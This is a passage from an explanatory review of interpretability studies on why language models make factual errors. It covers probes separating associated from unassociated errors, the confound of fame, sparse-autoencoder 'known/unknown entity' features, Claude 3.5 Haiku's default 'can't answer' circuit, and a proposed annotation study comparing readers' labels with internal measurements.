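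The first version also refused 29.5% of the questions the model had answered correctly, about the same share as for associated errors such as "Chicago". A developer who used this training would prevent most unassociated errors but lose nearly a third of the correct answers, and would still need an outside source to catch most associated errors.

### Attention and fame

Some of the internal differences follow from how the errors were labeled. Cheang and colleagues found that attention carried more information from the person's name to the end of the prompt in associated errors than in unassociated ones. They acknowledge that this result is expected, because they used attention to define the two groups.

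For independent evidence, the researchers corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, one layer at a time. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors but had less effect on unassociated ones. The test at the name is not fully independent of blocking attention to the name, because information about a name can reach later positions in these models only through attention. If blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the name will often have little effect too.

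The size of the name's activations is better evidence because measuring it requires no intervention. This size was about the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but for unassociated errors it fell to about 95% of that level in the middle layers. The difference is small, but it arises where the model processes the name, before it produces an answer.

The subjects' fame could explain much of it, because names that are common in training text tend to produce larger activations, and the unassociated errors were mostly about obscure people. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views.

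| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Page views alone predicted unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting that a person is obscure. Showing that the two kinds of error differ apart from the person's fame would require comparing errors about equally famous people. There should be enough data for this comparison, since over a third of the answers about the most popular subjects were unassociated errors.

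The finding that associated errors resemble correct answers is better supported. Page views did not separate the two groups at all, so a difference in fame is probably not masking a signal of truth. The best probe still reached only 0.69 in telling them apart. The bound by Kalai and colleagues concerns facts missing from the training text, so it does not by itself explain why a model gets facts about famous people wrong.

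### Recognizing the right answer

Another approach is to look for signs of how a model would answer if asked the same question many times. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict the pattern from the activations behind only the most probable answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models.

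| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| One right and one wrong answer, about equally often | 0.61 to 0.68 |

The activations therefore contain much information about scattered guessing but little about settled mistakes. This fits the results on associated errors, where probabilities also tend to be concentrated. Scattered guessing is close to what Farquhar and colleagues called confabulation, so the activations partly reflect their distinction. But Orgad and colleagues' scattered-guessing group includes questions that the model occasionally answers correctly, so the probe for that group detects spread in the answers, not fabrication as such.

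Orgad and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then used it to select whichever of the 30 answers it rated most likely to be right. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. They conclude that a model may encode the right answer and still give a wrong one.

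This is knowledge in a fairly weak sense. A student may recognize a name in a multiple-choice test without being able to recall it in an essay, and the probe was likewise given the right answer among the 30. But the result also shows a weakness in the HK− label. A model that fails six times may still have a signal in its activations that would pick out the right answer from a list.

Probes trained on one task often fail on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tested each on the others. When probes succeeded on a new dataset, most of that success came from information already available in the answer tokens' probabilities. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers infer that models have several separate signals of truthfulness, one for each kind of skill. A detector trained on quiz questions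 may therefore fail on arithmetic.

### Known names and unknown facts

A model can recognize a name without having the requested fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond when a model recognizes an entity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A person can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

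The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. One feature responded to known subjects of all four types, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another responded to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

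When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2B chat model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and it also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Random features served as a control, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model.

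The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the subject's name, even when the subject was famous. This suggests that unassociated errors can occur when the model fails to recognize the name and later layers take less information from it. The effects were weaker in the 9B model, which is a reason for caution about much larger models.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks something, and features for familiar names and topics suppress it. Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question,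 Claude named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can go wrong without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognized his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. They infer that recognizing a name can override the default refusal even when the model can't recall the fact.

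The researchers' evidence is less systematic than that of the other studies. They selected successful examples, and say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions also had to be very strong. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, so the account must be incomplete.

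The Karpathy example is also hard to classify under the two divisions. Like the Obama error, Claude's answer followed a real association, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning. But Claude may not have stored the title of any of his papers, in which case Simhi and colleagues would label the error HK−.

All these models came out in 2024 or earlier, and most have fewer than ten billion parameters. Gemma 2 27B, the largest model that Simhi and colleagues tested, made confident HK+ errors much like those of the 9B version. That is some evidence that the problem does not disappear with size, but we can infer little from it about the far more capable models of 2026.

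### What a reader can see

Readers see only the text, and a wrong birthplace looks the same whatever produced it. The table shows how the two internal methods would probably label four hypothetical cases.

| Wrong answer | What the model had learned | Simhi and colleagues | Cheang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Chicago. | The right birthplace, which it gives with another prompt | HK+ | Associated |
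| A famous Boston senator was born in Boston. | Her career, but not her birthplace | HK− | Associated |
| Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. | Nothing about her | HK− | Unassociated |
| The clinic moved in April. | A misprint that gave April | HK− | Associated |

Most definitions meant for readers would treat all four alike. Each is a factual error "within frame" by Marín's definition, because it gives the right sort of answer, and a hallucination under the HalluScore guidelines, because it is false and shows no doubt. The internal methods separate the cases but give conflicting results for the senator and the clinic. If an ordinary error is a mistake about something the model has learned, the division by association fits better, because only Johnston's birthplace had no learned association behind it.

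Errors that look different can also have the same cause. "Portland" looks like a slip, while a paragraph about Johnston's childhood there, with the name of the hospital, looks like an invention, but both could come from a model that had learned nothing about her. The same text can belong to different categories depending on which model produced it. Simhi and colleagues compared two models' HK+ errors on questions that both could answer, and found an overlap of only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

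A reader who looks up Obama will find Chicago in his biography and can guess where the error came from. HalOmi's third question similarly asks for a reasonable theory of how a wrong word came to be associated with the right one. An error by association would be harder to explain for a less famous person, because the link might appear only in the training text.

For translation, Dale and colleagues have already made a comparison of this kind, between the source's share and professionals' labels. For question answering, a similar test could work as follows:

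1. Ask an open model for two or three sentences about each of several thousand people, chosen to cover every level of fame. Longer answers give readers more to judge.
2. For each false claim, measure how much the model's probabilities change when attention to the person's name is blocked. Keep the number itself instead of applying a threshold. Separately, test whether the model can give the right answer with other prompts.
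3. Show three annotators the claim, the correct fact and a biography of the person, but none of the internal measurements. Ask whether the claim garbles something real or was invented.
4. Compare the annotators' labels with the internal measurements, separately for people of similar fame and for answers given with similar confidence.

The agreement among annotators would indicate how closely their labels could be expected to match the internal measurements. If their kappa was 0.6 and their labels closely followed the measurements, readers could infer something about the cause of a claim from the text. If the agreement was the same but the labels had almost no relation to the measurements, the annotators would be applying a consistent rule that reveals little about how the model produced the claim. If the relation disappeared among claims about equally famous people, the annotators and probes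 would probably both have been responding to fame.
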